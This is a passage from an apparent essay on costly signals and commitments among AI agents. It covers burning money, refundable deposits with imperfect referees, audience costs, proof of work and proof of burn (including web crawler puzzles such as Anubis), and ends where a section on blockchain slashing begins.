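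B also has to be quite sure of its inference. It gets 1 from using X if A uses X and 5 from using Y if A uses Y, so X is the better choice only if B thinks A is more than 5/6 likely to use X. A needs less confidence, because if it expects to end up with format Y unless it burns, burning and using X is worthwhile as long as B is more than 60 per cent likely to give way (5 × 0.6 − 2 = 1).

It is also unclear why B should have prepared for a burn. In round 2, B deletes certain plans because they would do badly if A burned and then used X, but by round 5 A has deleted burning altogether. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) describes a solution by Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, in which players treat dominated strategies as infinitely unlikely but not impossible, so B still has a reason to plan for a burn. This makes the argument consistent, but it requires the two players to assume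 a lot about each other.

### What people do

Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found little sign that people reason this way. First movers burned money only about 6 per cent of the time. When players saw the game as a single table of payoffs, the option to burn gave the first mover no advantage. When they saw it as a sequence of moves, the first mover did better, but also did better when the first "choice" was between two identical games. Going first seems to have been enough to draw attention to the first mover's preferred outcome.

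Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2013), in *Shaping beliefs in experimental markets for expert services*, tested the idea in a market where an expert knows more than the consumer about what service the consumer needs, as a car mechanic often does. They let some consumers burn money. In theory, this would show how much the consumers expected from the deal, and an expert prone to guilt would not want to disappoint them. The option didn't improve how experts treated consumers, whether consumers used it or not, but non-binding promises from the experts did. Beck and colleagues were not surprised that an unused option had no effect, since an effect would require many layers of reasoning, but they were puzzled that actually burning money had none either.

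A later experiment in Wrocław, Poland, made the game much easier to follow. The participants, 96 students, chose between a large and a small set of coloured shapes and earned points for the shapes they received. They also practised without burning before the main rounds. In one version, first movers who burned nothing got 6 points if only they chose the large set, 4 if only they chose the small set, and 3 if both players chose the same set. Burning lowered each payoff by 1 point.

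First movers burned in 37.5 per cent of rounds. They got their preferred outcome 38 per cent of the time after burning, compared with 12 per cent when they didn't burn. In a control condition, first movers did not know which of two keys would burn the point, so burning was accidental and revealed nothing about their plans. Burning then had almost no effect on either player's choices. The researchers also tracked the eye movements of one person in each group of six. Second movers looked at the option the first mover had rejected in 62.5 per cent of rounds when the choice was deliberate, but in only 14 per cent when it was accidental. This is good evidence that people can infer what a player plans to do from the player's decision to burn.

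The better outcomes that followed burning still don't seem to have made up for the lost point. With the payoffs above, first movers who kept their point averaged about 3.85. Those who burned it averaged at most 3.76, even if they got the next-best payoff whenever they missed the best one. The comparison is rough because players chose for themselves when to burn.

The theory's more surprising prediction, that having the option to burn would be enough, was much less accurate. The theory implies that first movers who didn't burn would always get their preferred outcome, but half the time their partner took the large set and left them with the small one. In the practice rounds, where nobody could burn, this happened 41 per cent of the time. Some second movers may have thought that a first mover who didn't burn would give way, the opposite of what forward induction implies. The difference could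 also reflect experience, since the practice rounds came first.

Experiments with safe outside options have produced more support for forward induction, but here too confidence in the other player matters. Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) asked players about their reasoning and found that first movers often understood what giving up the safe option could signal, but doubted that their partners would understand it. *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) studied a game in which forward induction conflicted with an equilibrium that stood out and was less risky for players unsure of each other. That equilibrium matched people's choices much better than forward induction did.

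A burn can be easier to understand when players can also talk. Blume and colleagues (2017) let the first mover say what they planned to do as well as burn money, and burning then had the intended effect. But even a slight increase in the cost of burning sharply reduced how often people did it.

### Would AI agents reason further?

These experiments tested people, and language models may behave differently. An AI agent can easily carry out the deletions, since a short program could work through all eleven rounds of the 90-and-72 example. But it still has to judge whether its partner will do the same. If B thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that A has not followed the argument and will use Y, B should use Y as well, however good its own reasoning is.

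Two copies of the same model have an advantage because each has some reason to expect the other to reason as it does. They would still need to know that they were copies and that their operators had not given them different instructions. Agents from different developers have less reason to expect similar reasoning. A model that has learned mainly from human behaviour might treat a decision not to burn as a sign of weakness, as some people in Wrocław may have done. An agent that relied on the five-round argument with such a partner could choose a different format from its partner and get nothing.

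B also has to know how much A loses by burning the units. If A's operator refunds the 2 units, burning and then using Y is no longer a losing strategy, and the argument fails in the first round. It fails in the same way if A values format Y much more than B thinks. If A's true payoff from sharing format Y is 4, A could burn 2 units, use Y and still gain 2.

Better reasoning would not remove the problem of counter-signals and could make it worse, because two agents that understood the theory would each want to burn last. The option to burn would work as Ben-Porath and Dekel describe only if something outside the agents gave one of them the exclusive right to it, and the other would have little reason to agree to that. If the agents can settle on such a rule in advance, they could just as easily agree to toss a coin for the format, and then neither would have to guess how many steps ahead the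 other was thinking.

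## Deposits lost only when a promise is broken

When an agent burns resources, observers have to infer why. A deposit leaves them less to infer because it changes the agent's incentives. If the deposit is large enough, even an agent that cares nothing for its partner or its reputation will keep its promise. The partner only has to know the terms and trust whoever decides whether the agent broke its promise.

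### The smallest deposit that works

In the dataset swap, A gains 1 unit by sending junk instead of real data, whatever B does. If A would lose a deposit of more than 1 unit by sending junk, sending real data becomes its dominant action.

In other exchanges, the gain from cheating may depend on what the other agent does. Suppose an agent that sends real data and receives junk ends up with −3 rather than 0, perhaps because a rival can use the data against it. If B sends junk, A gains 4 units by sending junk too. With deposits of 2 units each, neither agent has a reason to cheat a partner it expects to send real data, because it would gain 1 and lose 2. But an agent that expects junk would still send junk, because losing the deposit is better than being exploited. Both could then end up with −1, whereas without deposits they would each have got 1. Only a deposit of more than 4 makes cooperation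 dominant and removes this risk.

Wealth matters less for deposits than for burning, provided that the agent would be cheating for money. A rich agent may readily burn $100, but it has no more reason than a poor one to forfeit a $100 deposit to gain $50. If the agent wants something other than money, such as territory or a goal of its own, a rich agent may be willing to lose a deposit that would deter a poor one.

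### When the referee makes mistakes

Someone or something has to judge whether A's dataset was junk, and will sometimes get it wrong. Let q be the probability that an agent loses its deposit of D units after defecting, and f the probability that it loses its deposit after cooperating. If B cooperates, A can expect 2 − fD from cooperating and 3 − qD from defecting. Cooperating is better if (q − f)D > 1, so the deposit must satisfy

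D > 1/(q − f).

The condition is the same if B defects, because A's gain from defecting is again 1.

False accusations also limit how large the deposit can be. If both agents post deposits and cooperate, each gets 2 − fD on average. Without deposits, both would defect and get 1. Posting deposits is therefore worthwhile only if D < 1/f.

With q = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the deposit must be more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and less than 10. The table shows A's average payoffs when B cooperates.

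| Deposit | A cooperates | A defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | −5 |

A deposit of 1 would be borderline with a perfect referee, but with this referee A is clearly better off cheating. A deposit of 5 would easily deter A, but false accusations would cost an honest agent half a unit on average. The cheapest deposit that deters A is just above the minimum and costs an honest agent about f/(q − f), or 0.14 units, on average.

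A deposit can satisfy both conditions only if q is more than twice f. This makes false accusations a more serious problem than missed violations. A referee who catches only 15 per cent of defectors but never accuses an honest agent is good enough, because a deposit of 7 deters cheating and honest agents never lose it. No deposit works with a referee who catches 80 per cent of defectors but also punishes 40 per cent of honest agents, because it would have to be both above and below 2.5.

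The same factor appears in a trade between strangers that Schwartzbach (2021) analyses in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*. A seller asks $100 for an item that the seller values at $50. The seller first decides whether to ship it, then the buyer decides whether to pay. Without deposits the buyer would never pay, so the seller would never ship. Schwartzbach adds a contract that consults a referee only if the buyer disputes delivery. To make cheating at least $100 worse than honesty for either party, the buyer must deposit $200 and the seller $50 if the referee is always right. If the referee is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the deposits rise to $225 and about $56. At 40 per cent they rise to $600 and $150, and at 50 per cent no deposit is large enough.

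Schwartzbach's scheme also protects honest traders from the referee's mistakes. If the buyer accepts the item, both sides get their deposits back without a ruling. The winner of a dispute receives a small payment, which is $25 for the buyer when the referee's error rate is 10 per cent. A buyer who honestly reports a missing item then has a 90 per cent chance of receiving $25 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $225, so the buyer breaks even on average.

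The exact deposits depend on how much the seller values the item, which is usually not available to the contract. In a simpler version, both sides deposit the price. Cheating then costs at least $80 rather than $100, but the contract requires only the price and still tolerates some error. Every version needs evidence. If two courses of action produce the same evidence, q equals f and the expected loss is the same for both, whatever the size of the deposit.

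### Why posting a deposit alone doesn't help

If only one agent posts a deposit, that agent gets 0 from the swap even with a perfect referee, because its partner still does better by sending junk.

The decision whether to post a deposit therefore has these payoffs:

| | B posts | B doesn't post |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A doesn't post** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This repeats the original prisoner's dilemma, with posting a deposit in place of cooperating. Each agent wants to stay free while the other is bound, so neither posts.

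Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, proposed a deposit scheme for public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contribute. Each member first decides whether to pay a deposit. If everyone pays, members get their deposits back when they contribute their share. If anyone refuses, those who paid get an immediate refund and the group plays the game without deposits.

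In the dataset swap, this rule replaces both lopsided outcomes in the table with 1, 1. If B posts, A gets 2 by posting and 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way, so posting can no longer hurt A. Gerber and Wichardt showed that, with suitable deposits, it is an equilibrium at every stage of the game for all players to commit and then contribute fully. In the dataset swap, both agents refusing is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

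The unanimity requirement gives every member a veto, which becomes awkward in a large group. Relaxing it again tempts members to stay out while others bind themselves. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested both arrangements in the laboratory. With deposits, groups came close to the best possible result when the agreement needed everyone to join, but deposits worked much less well and sometimes disrupted cooperation when it needed only some of them.

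Kurzban et al. (2001) describe an experiment in which a player's pledge to contribute bound either the whole group to the same amount or only the player who made it. Pledges and contributions reached as much as 73 per cent of players' money when a pledge bound everyone, but only 36 per cent when it bound the pledger alone.

### One deposit for many exchanges

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly don't need a new deposit each time. Suppose A and B know they will swap datasets exactly ten times. Without deposits, both will defect in the tenth swap, because there is no later swap in which to punish them. Since they will defect in the tenth whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and by the same reasoning they will defect in every earlier swap too.

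In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) break this chain with a deposit that an intermediary holds until the end. An agent that cheats loses its deposit, and both agents defect from then on. In the early swaps, the prospect of losing future cooperation is enough to keep an agent honest. The deposit matters mainly at the end, when little cooperation is left to lose. In the dataset swap, a deposit of just over 1 unit can therefore support all ten exchanges. A smaller deposit cannot work, however patient the agents are and however many swaps they make, because it would not cover the gain from cheating in the last one.

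Honest agents get their money back, so the deposit costs them only the use of it until then. Suppose a unit received one swap later is worth 1 per cent less. An agent that pays 1 unit after the first swap and recovers it after the tenth loses about 0.09 units. If it pays after the eighth swap instead, it loses about 0.02. The agents can wait that long because each still gains enough from the remaining swaps to make paying worthwhile. Paying earlier leaves more room for miscalculation, which may justify some of the extra cost.

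The agents don't have to bind themselves to make these payments, since each payment is in their own interest when it falls due. But the intermediary must be bound to follow a refund rule that it announced before the first swap, and it must hold the money and see what both agents did. This solves the problem of two agents that can't trust each other only if both can trust the intermediary, or an automatic system that does its job.

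Ending all cooperation after one violation is also harsh on a group in which only one member cheated. Salizzoni and colleagues consider a public goods game in which some members keep contributing after another cheats. The group loses less, but the cheat still benefits from their contributions, so deterring cheating requires a larger deposit.

### Penalties for backing down

A deposit can also support a threat, if the agent loses it by backing down. The nearest equivalent in international politics is an audience cost, the punishment leaders face from their own public if they back down. In Fearon's models, leaders tie their hands by exposing themselves to this punishment. A leader who means a threat never suffers it, because either the threat works or the leader fights. A leader who sinks costs instead bears them in every case, so tying hands works out better on average.

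Fearon was puzzled that observers' inferences make bluffing pointless in his models but do not seem to in some real crises. Sawada and colleagues suggest this may be because leaders cannot create a penalty large enough to rule out bluffing.

The defender is the same as in the burning example. The high type values the prize at 3 and fighting at 0.3, while the low type values them at 0.8 and −1.02. A defender known to be the high type deters 40 per cent of challengers. The defender can now accept a penalty instead of burning anything, and the penalty applies only if a challenger attacks and the defender gives up the prize.

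A low type that accepts a penalty of s and bluffs keeps the prize with probability 0.4 and pays s with probability 0.6. The bluff is worth 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6s, which falls to zero when s is 8/15, or about 0.53. At that level the high type accepts the penalty, the low type declines it, and challengers can tell them apart. The penalty has to be larger than the burn of 0.32 that would also separate the types, because a bluffer pays the penalty only if attacked. Nobody ever pays it, because only the high type accepts it, and the high type fights when attacked. If the defender is the high type with probability 0.8, its average payoff is 0.8 × 1.38 = 1.104, compared with 0.848 when the high type burns 0.32 and 1.084 under the cheapest burning rule.

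Smaller penalties are much less effective. The table shows Sawada and colleagues' equilibrium for the same numbers, under three limits on the penalty the defender can create.

| Largest possible penalty | How often a low type bluffs | Challengers deterred by the signal | Chance of war | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always | 25% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 32% of the time | 33% | 0.53 | 0.96 |
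| 8/15 or more | Never | 40% | 0.48 | 1.10 |

Bluffing makes war more likely even though bluffers never fight. Some challengers would leave a known high type alone but attack because they might be facing a low type, and war follows if the defender is in fact a high type.

A weak penalty can also be worse for the defender than none. With no penalty and no burning, the defender's average payoff is 0.81. As the maximum penalty rises from 0 to about 0.26, low types still always bluff and lose more when challengers attack, so the average falls to 0.77. Above 0.26, some low types stop bluffing and the average rises. It exceeds the payoff from burning 0.32 only when the maximum penalty reaches about 0.31.

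A penalty above 1.02 is large enough to create a different problem, because a low type that has accepted it would rather fight than back down. In the example so far, the low type declines such a penalty, because being committed to fight would be worth 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.02 = −0.29. But Sawada and colleagues also consider challengers who value the prize less, so that a defender who is sure to fight deters two-thirds of them. Being committed to fight is then worth about 0.19 to the low type, so it accepts the penalty and becomes as dangerous to attack as the high type.

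Every attack in this second case leads to war, and a third of challengers attack, so the chance of war is 0.33. If only high types fought, the chance would be 0.27 when four defenders in five are high types and 0.07 when one in five is. In the latter case, committing the low types to fight as well makes war five times as likely. The defender still prefers the large penalty because it gains more from the extra deterrence than it loses in the wars, but the challengers who end up in those wars have no say in the choice.

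### How strong are audience costs?

The size of the penalty is therefore crucial, but audience costs are hard to measure. Sawada and colleagues cite many studies that find signs of these costs, but note less evidence that the costs are usually large enough to bind a leader. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek quotes, examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

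A penalty also has to be visible to the other side. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 people in the United States to judge a threat from the target's point of view. Respondents recognised that the foreign leader would face audience costs for backing down, and expected them to be about as large for a dictator as for a democratic leader. This supports the claim that the other side can see the penalty, but recognising that a penalty exists is easier than judging whether it is worse than a war.

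Leaders may also choose to avoid strong commitments. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states rarely tie their hands, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He argues that governments design a way out of commitments usually seen as binding, including alliance treaties and small "tripwire" forces stationed abroad, whose deaths would supposedly compel their government to fight. If he is right, audience costs are often small partly because leaders want them to be.

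An AI agent's deposit avoids some of this uncertainty, since everyone can see how much the agent will lose and what will trigger the loss. But observers may not know how much the operator wants the prize, so they may be unable to tell whether the deposit is large enough to stop a bluff. The operator also faces a version of Reiter's problem, because a larger deposit is more convincing but could force the agent to carry out a threat after circumstances have changed.

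### Paying now or paying later

An agent hands over a deposit at the start, while a leader incurs an audience cost only after backing down. The table gives an example of each of Quek's four kinds of cost.

| | The signaller pays whatever it does | The cost depends on whether it follows through |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | Sunk cost, such as building a military base abroad | Reducible cost, such as a refundable deposit |
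| **Pays later** | Installment cost, such as running the base | Tied hands, such as a fine for backing down |

Running costs can rival construction costs. Quek puts the cost of keeping nuclear weapons at a single NATO base at about $260 million a year, compared with a total of $384 million for building the special facilities for them at existing airbases. But a government can stop paying installments, unless closing the base would cost more than keeping it open. An installment signal may therefore need a separate commitment to keep paying, while a sunk cost never does.

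Reducible costs include more than deposits. A government that buys weapons or builds bomb shelters in advance has already paid part of the cost of a war, so fighting would cost it less. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced that the families of American personnel had left the base at Guantanamo. Shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, he also received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war, though neither would have helped the United States win a battle. They can't fully explain Khrushchev's proposal, because he also learned at about the same time that American forces had gone on high alert.

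In Quek's survey about Country X, people rated how likely it was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These are the average ratings:

| Size of the cost | Sunk | Tied hands | Installment | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.42 | 4.45 | 4.00 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 4.18 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 4.27 | 4.91 | 4.35 | 4.95 |

Raising the cost from 0 to 10 clearly increased credibility for sunk and reducible costs. The evidence of an increase was weaker for tied hands (p = 0.035), and for installments the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could easily have been chance (p = 0.147). At a cost of 2, ratings were slightly lower than at 0 for everything except reducible costs, as they might be if people took a small cost as a sign of half-heartedness, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

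Quek suggests that the prospect of getting money back may be especially easy to grasp. The apparent advantage of small refundable costs may also be due in large part to an unusually low starting point. A refundable payment and a later fine of the same size give X the same incentive, and people rated them almost equally at both 2 and 10. The ratings differed mainly at 0, where they were 3.11 for the refundable payment and 4.45 for the fine. X paid nothing in either case, so the wording of the scenarios must have affected the answers.

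People may react differently again when they receive such signals with real money at stake. In earlier experiments with sunk costs, Quek had participants play a signalling game for money. Those he had assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts. But participants who saw the signal were no more likely to give way than those who received a free threat.

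## Proof of work and proof of burn: what a verified expense shows

An agent that burns resources can persuade others only if they can check that the resources are gone. Software agents can prove this in two ways without a trusted witness. Proof of work is the answer to a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and very little to check. Proof of burn is a public record of a payment that nobody can ever collect.

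### From junk mail to Bitcoin

Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) proposed a way to deter bulk email without charging friends for writing to each other: senders would do a moderately hard calculation for every message. The sender applies a "pricing function" to a combination of the message, the time and the recipient's address. The recipient's software checks the answer and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time isn't recent.

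A pricing function must take moderate effort to compute and very little to check. Computing many answers must also take about as much effort per answer as computing one, or bulk senders would do less work per message. Dwork and Naor's simplest candidate is finding a square root modulo a large prime. For a 1,024-bit prime, known methods need at least about 1,000 multiplications to find the root, but checking it takes only one.

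They give the example of a calculation that takes 10 seconds to do and a hundredth of a second to check. If each message required this calculation, one computer could send 8,640 messages a day and would need almost four months to send a million.

Some of their functions have a secret shortcut, so that an authority could sell cheap mailings to senders it approved of. But anyone who holds the shortcut can produce answers with almost no computation, so those answers are poor evidence of effort. Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997 without knowing of the earlier paper, has no shortcut. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Back (2002) explains in *Hashcash* that the sender takes a text that identifies the recipient, adds a number, and keeps changing the number until the hash begins with enough zeros.

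If the hash must begin with n zero bits, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. The sender therefore needs 2ⁿ hashes on average, while the recipient needs one to check the answer (*What is proof-of-work?*, 2018). In *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (2026), the programmer Zakaria assumes that a web browser computes 500,000 hashes a second and a dedicated program 50 million. The table uses these speeds.

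| Zero bits required | Average number of hashes | Time in a browser | Time in a dedicated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.13 seconds | 0.0013 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 34 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 2.4 hours | 86 seconds |

If renting a processor costs 5 cents an hour, a million 24-bit proofs from the dedicated program would cost about $4.70.

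These are averages, and a lucky sender may succeed on the first attempt. About 14 per cent of searches take more than twice the average effort, and 0.7 per cent more than five times. Juels and Brainard suggested setting several smaller puzzles instead of one large one. Sixteen puzzles of 16 bits take the same average effort as one of 20 bits, but the standard deviation is a quarter as large.

Bitcoin uses a similar puzzle to protect a shared ledger. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) proposed grouping payments into blocks, each of which includes the hash of the previous block and a proof of work. Changing an old payment changes its block's hash, so a forger has to redo the work for that block and all later ones while other computers keep adding new blocks.

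### Coins that nobody can spend

A typical Bitcoin address is the hash of a public key. To spend coins held there, the owner has to reveal the public key and sign with the matching private key. An agent could burn coins by sending them to an address and deleting the private key, but nobody else could be sure it hadn't kept a copy.

The agent therefore has to use an address that others can see didn't come from a key. It can hash a message, such as "A's offer to B, 5 December", change the last bit of the result and use that as the address. Anyone can repeat these steps. Without the changed bit, the "message" could be a public key whose private key the agent holds. To spend the coins, someone would have to find a key whose hash matched the address, which would take around 10⁴⁸ attempts for a 160-bit address. Bitcoin also allows payments with a spending condition that always fails, and these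 can carry a short message.

Paying an enormous transaction fee would be less convincing, because the agent's operator may run the computer that collects the fee.

The real loss can also be smaller than the value of the coins burned. Burning coins makes the remaining ones scarcer, so if the currency's total value stays the same, each remaining coin is worth more. An agent that owns a share s of all the coins then loses only about 1 − s of the value of a small burn. This hardly matters with a widely held currency, but an operator that issued its own token and still holds 90 per cent of it would lose only about $10 by burning $100 worth.

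### What the proofs establish

| | Proof of work | Proof of burn |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Roughly how much computing someone did | Exactly how many coins someone destroyed |
| Purpose | The text included in the puzzle | The text included in the payment |
| Latest possible date | When someone published the proof | When the payment entered the ledger |
| Who acted | Unknown | Whoever controlled the paying key |

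Neither proof shows who ultimately bore the cost, since an operator may have refunded the agent or the coins may have been stolen. Neither shows what the agent will do later. If an agent burns 100 coins alongside the words "I will deliver tomorrow", everyone can verify the amount, the words and the date, but the agent has no more reason to deliver than it had before the burn.

The date in a proof-of-work puzzle also doesn't prove when the work was done, because a sender can write next month's date in the puzzle and solve it today. Back described an attacker who spends a year preparing proofs that all become valid on the same day, then uses them to overwhelm a service. The remedy is to include something unpredictable in the puzzle, such as that week's winning lottery numbers or a random challenge from the recipient, so that the work can't be done before the numbers or challenge are known.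 The recipient also needs to keep a list of proofs it has accepted, or senders could use the same one twice.

AI agents can most naturally use proof of work to show that they are selective about the offers they send. If an agent can write a million personalised offers as easily as one, it might attach 10 seconds of work to each. The recipient then knows that the sender thought this offer was worth 10 seconds of computing, but not whether the offer is honest.

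### Making false identities expensive

Charging for each new identity can make a Sybil attack unprofitable. Suppose a marketplace gives each new agent a free trial worth $2. An operator that invents 1,000 agents collects $2,000. If each agent must first burn $3 in a payment that includes its public key, the operator loses $1,000. An honest agent pays the $3 only once. Without the key in the payment, the operator could use the same burn for all 1,000 agents.

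Paying for identities doesn't prove that they belong to different operators. If 1,000 votes are worth $10,000 to an operator, buying them for $3,000 is profitable. Bitcoin avoids this problem by giving computers influence in proportion to their computing power. An operator that divides its machines among 1,000 names has the same chance of adding the next block as it would under one name.

An expensive identity can also give its owner a reason to behave, even though burning alone cannot. In the dataset swap, A gains 1 unit by sending junk. Suppose agents share records, refuse to deal with any key that has been used to cheat, and must burn 1.5 units to establish a new key. An agent that wants to keep trading then loses more by cheating than it gains. The coins it burned for the old key are gone either way, but cheating would force it to burn more. This stops working at the agent's last deal,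 when it has no further use for a key, whereas a deposit would still deter it.

### The same proof costs some agents far less

Spence's signal separates good workers from bad ones because it is easier for the good ones to acquire. With proof of work, the agents the puzzle should keep out can be the ones that solve it more easily. By Zakaria's figures, a crawler with a dedicated program takes 0.02 seconds to solve a puzzle that takes a person's browser 2 seconds. Electricity prices widen the gap, since a proof that uses a kilowatt-hour costs one operator 5 cents and another 30. Someone who has hijacked other people's computers pays for neither the hardware nor the power.

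One response is to make puzzles depend on memory. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor built on the observation that memory speeds differ much less between machines than processor speeds do. The Tor Project, which maintains an anonymity network, chose a puzzle for its hidden services that limits the advantage of graphics cards and other programmable hardware. It worried less about custom chips because developing one costs over $1 million, and a simple software patch could then make the chip useless, though a cryptocurrency can't change its puzzle so easily.

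Proof of burn avoids the hardware problem because a coin has roughly the same market price for everyone. Burning a coin is still a smaller sacrifice for a rich agent than for a poor one. Proof of burn also requires an agent to have coins, whereas any computer can do some proof of work.

### Puzzles as barriers to web crawlers

Websites now use proof of work against automated visitors on a large scale. CAPTCHAs try to distinguish people from programs, whereas proof of work, which *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) also counts as a form of admission control, requires both to perform computation. Cloudflare offers a free proof-of-work service for suspicious traffic, and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.7 per cent of websites used some Cloudflare service in May 2026.

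Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in January 2025, blocks a page until the visitor's browser has found a hash with the required number of zeros. In August 2025, the security researcher Ormandy calculated how long this would take a crawler, in a piece also titled *Anubis*. The default difficulty was four hexadecimal zeros, or 16 bits, and each solution gave access to a site for a week. A free cloud machine could compute about 2²¹ hashes a second, so it could get a week's access to all 11,508 sites that Ormandy guessed were using Anubis in about six minutes (11,508 × 2¹⁶ ÷ 2²¹ seconds). Ormandy also found that Anubis would accept an old solution again the next day, which the maintainer fixed within minutes of the report.

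Requiring a proof from every internet address would still demand little computation from a crawler. Casden, Romani and colleagues reported in *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) that the University of North Carolina's libraries received 3.6 million requests from 207,351 addresses in one week of late 2024. They suspected that the crawlers were using a network of proxies in people's homes. Ormandy's free machine could have produced a 16-bit proof for each of those addresses in under two hours.

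Site operators have nevertheless reported large benefits. In the forum discussion *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, an operator of the publishing platforms Journal.fi and Edition.fi wrote that Anubis had cut traffic by 60 to 70 per cent, with no reports of real visitors being shut out. That is one operator's account, and people who can't open a page may leave without reporting it. But Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, also found that Anubis greatly reduced server load.

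The computing bill is too small to explain such a drop. More likely, many crawlers lacked software to solve the puzzle, so getting past Anubis depended on how well their developers had prepared. Brucker expected crawlers to add that software once enough sites used Anubis, and the code-hosting site Codeberg reported in August 2025 that many had done so. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the development of Linux, found that bots were solving 20-bit puzzles. Raising the requirement to 24 bits made the site usable "only to extremely patient people".

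AI agents have made it even easier to get past the barrier. Zakaria asked a language model to read the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive, which Anubis protects, and the model wrote a program that solves the puzzle. People still have to wait and use battery power, and those whose browsers don't run JavaScript can't get in. Zakaria calculated that 10 million two-second puzzles a day would take up about 230 years of people's time every year.

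Developers have responded by changing the puzzle. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory, which reduces the advantage of graphics cards. The puzzle uses WebAssembly, which runs fast programs in a browser. An earlier post, *I hate compilers*, raised the problem that some visitors have turned WebAssembly off. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) explores puzzles that AI agents must solve by reasoning, which takes far more computing than a few thousand hashes.

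Anubis's documentation recommends combining proof of work with stronger methods, such as identifying a visitor's software. The North Carolina libraries eventually adopted a similar combination in Cloudflare Turnstile, which uses small challenges along with checks on the browser and the visitor's behaviour. Server load returned to normal within hours, although the libraries also had to restore an earlier ban on visitors making unusually complicated searches. Only two incidents affected legitimate users in four months. The other checks may account for most of this success, so it is weak evidence for proof of work.

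### When the other side may not have seen it

A website always knows whether a visitor has solved its puzzle. Between two agents, a commitment or an expense may go unnoticed, and in 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even a small chance of this can matter a great deal. Savani and von Stengel (2014), in *Game Theory Explorer*, work through Bagwell's example. It is a simple game of competition between two firms, which could equally be two agents, A and B, that supply the same service:

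| | B cuts back | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **A doesn't expand** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A and B choose at the same time, A does better by not expanding, whatever B does. B carries on, and each gets 4. If A can expand first, and the expansion is irreversible and B can see it, B does best to cut back, and A gets 5.

Now suppose B misreads A's move 1 per cent of the time. If B is certain that A will expand, it will treat any sign that A hasn't expanded as a misreading, and cut back anyway. But if B cuts back whatever it sees, A can get 6 by not expanding, so B's prediction would be wrong. The only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is the one where A doesn't expand and both get 4, as if A had never been able to move first.

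Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that randomising restores most of A's advantage. In this example, A expands 99 per cent of the time. When B sees no expansion, it is equally likely that A didn't expand and that B misread the move. B therefore gets 2.5 on average from either reply, and cuts back 24 times out of 49. That makes A indifferent between expanding and not expanding, and the average payoffs are 4.99 for A and 2.01 for B, almost the same as with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that such an equilibrium exists more generally when the noise is small, and that one theory of how players choose among equilibria predicts it.

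Their reply shows that noise needn't destroy the value of commitment, but A still depends on B expecting the right equilibrium. The equilibrium in which both get 4 survives, and so does another mixed equilibrium with payoffs close to that. A is also indifferent between expanding and not expanding, so it has no strong reason to keep to exactly 99 per cent.

Noise does less damage when a burn reveals an agent's type, because a missing burn is then evidence about the type too. In the deterrence example, suppose four defenders in five are high types, which burn 0.32, while low types burn nothing. A challenger that detects burns with a 1 per cent error rate and sees none should put the chance that the defender is a high type at only about 4 per cent.

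Cryptographic proofs remove only part of the noise in Bagwell's game. If A's expansion leaves a record on a ledger, B can't be fooled by a forgery, but it may still miss a genuine record, which is enough for Bagwell's argument to hold. B can check the ledger itself, but if checking takes even a little effort and B is already certain that A has expanded, B has no reason to check, and A then has no reason to expand.

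## Slashing in blockchain networks and in markets for AI agents

A deposit that backs a promise needs no human referee if breaking the promise leaves evidence that a program can check. To keep their records consistent, some blockchains hold deposits from the people who maintain the ledger, and destroy part or all of a deposit when someone submits proof that its owner broke a rule. This automatic penalty is called slashing. Ethereum has used slashing for years with billions of dollars at stake, and several researchers now want similar deposits for AI agents, whose promises are usually harder to check.

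### Contradictory signatures

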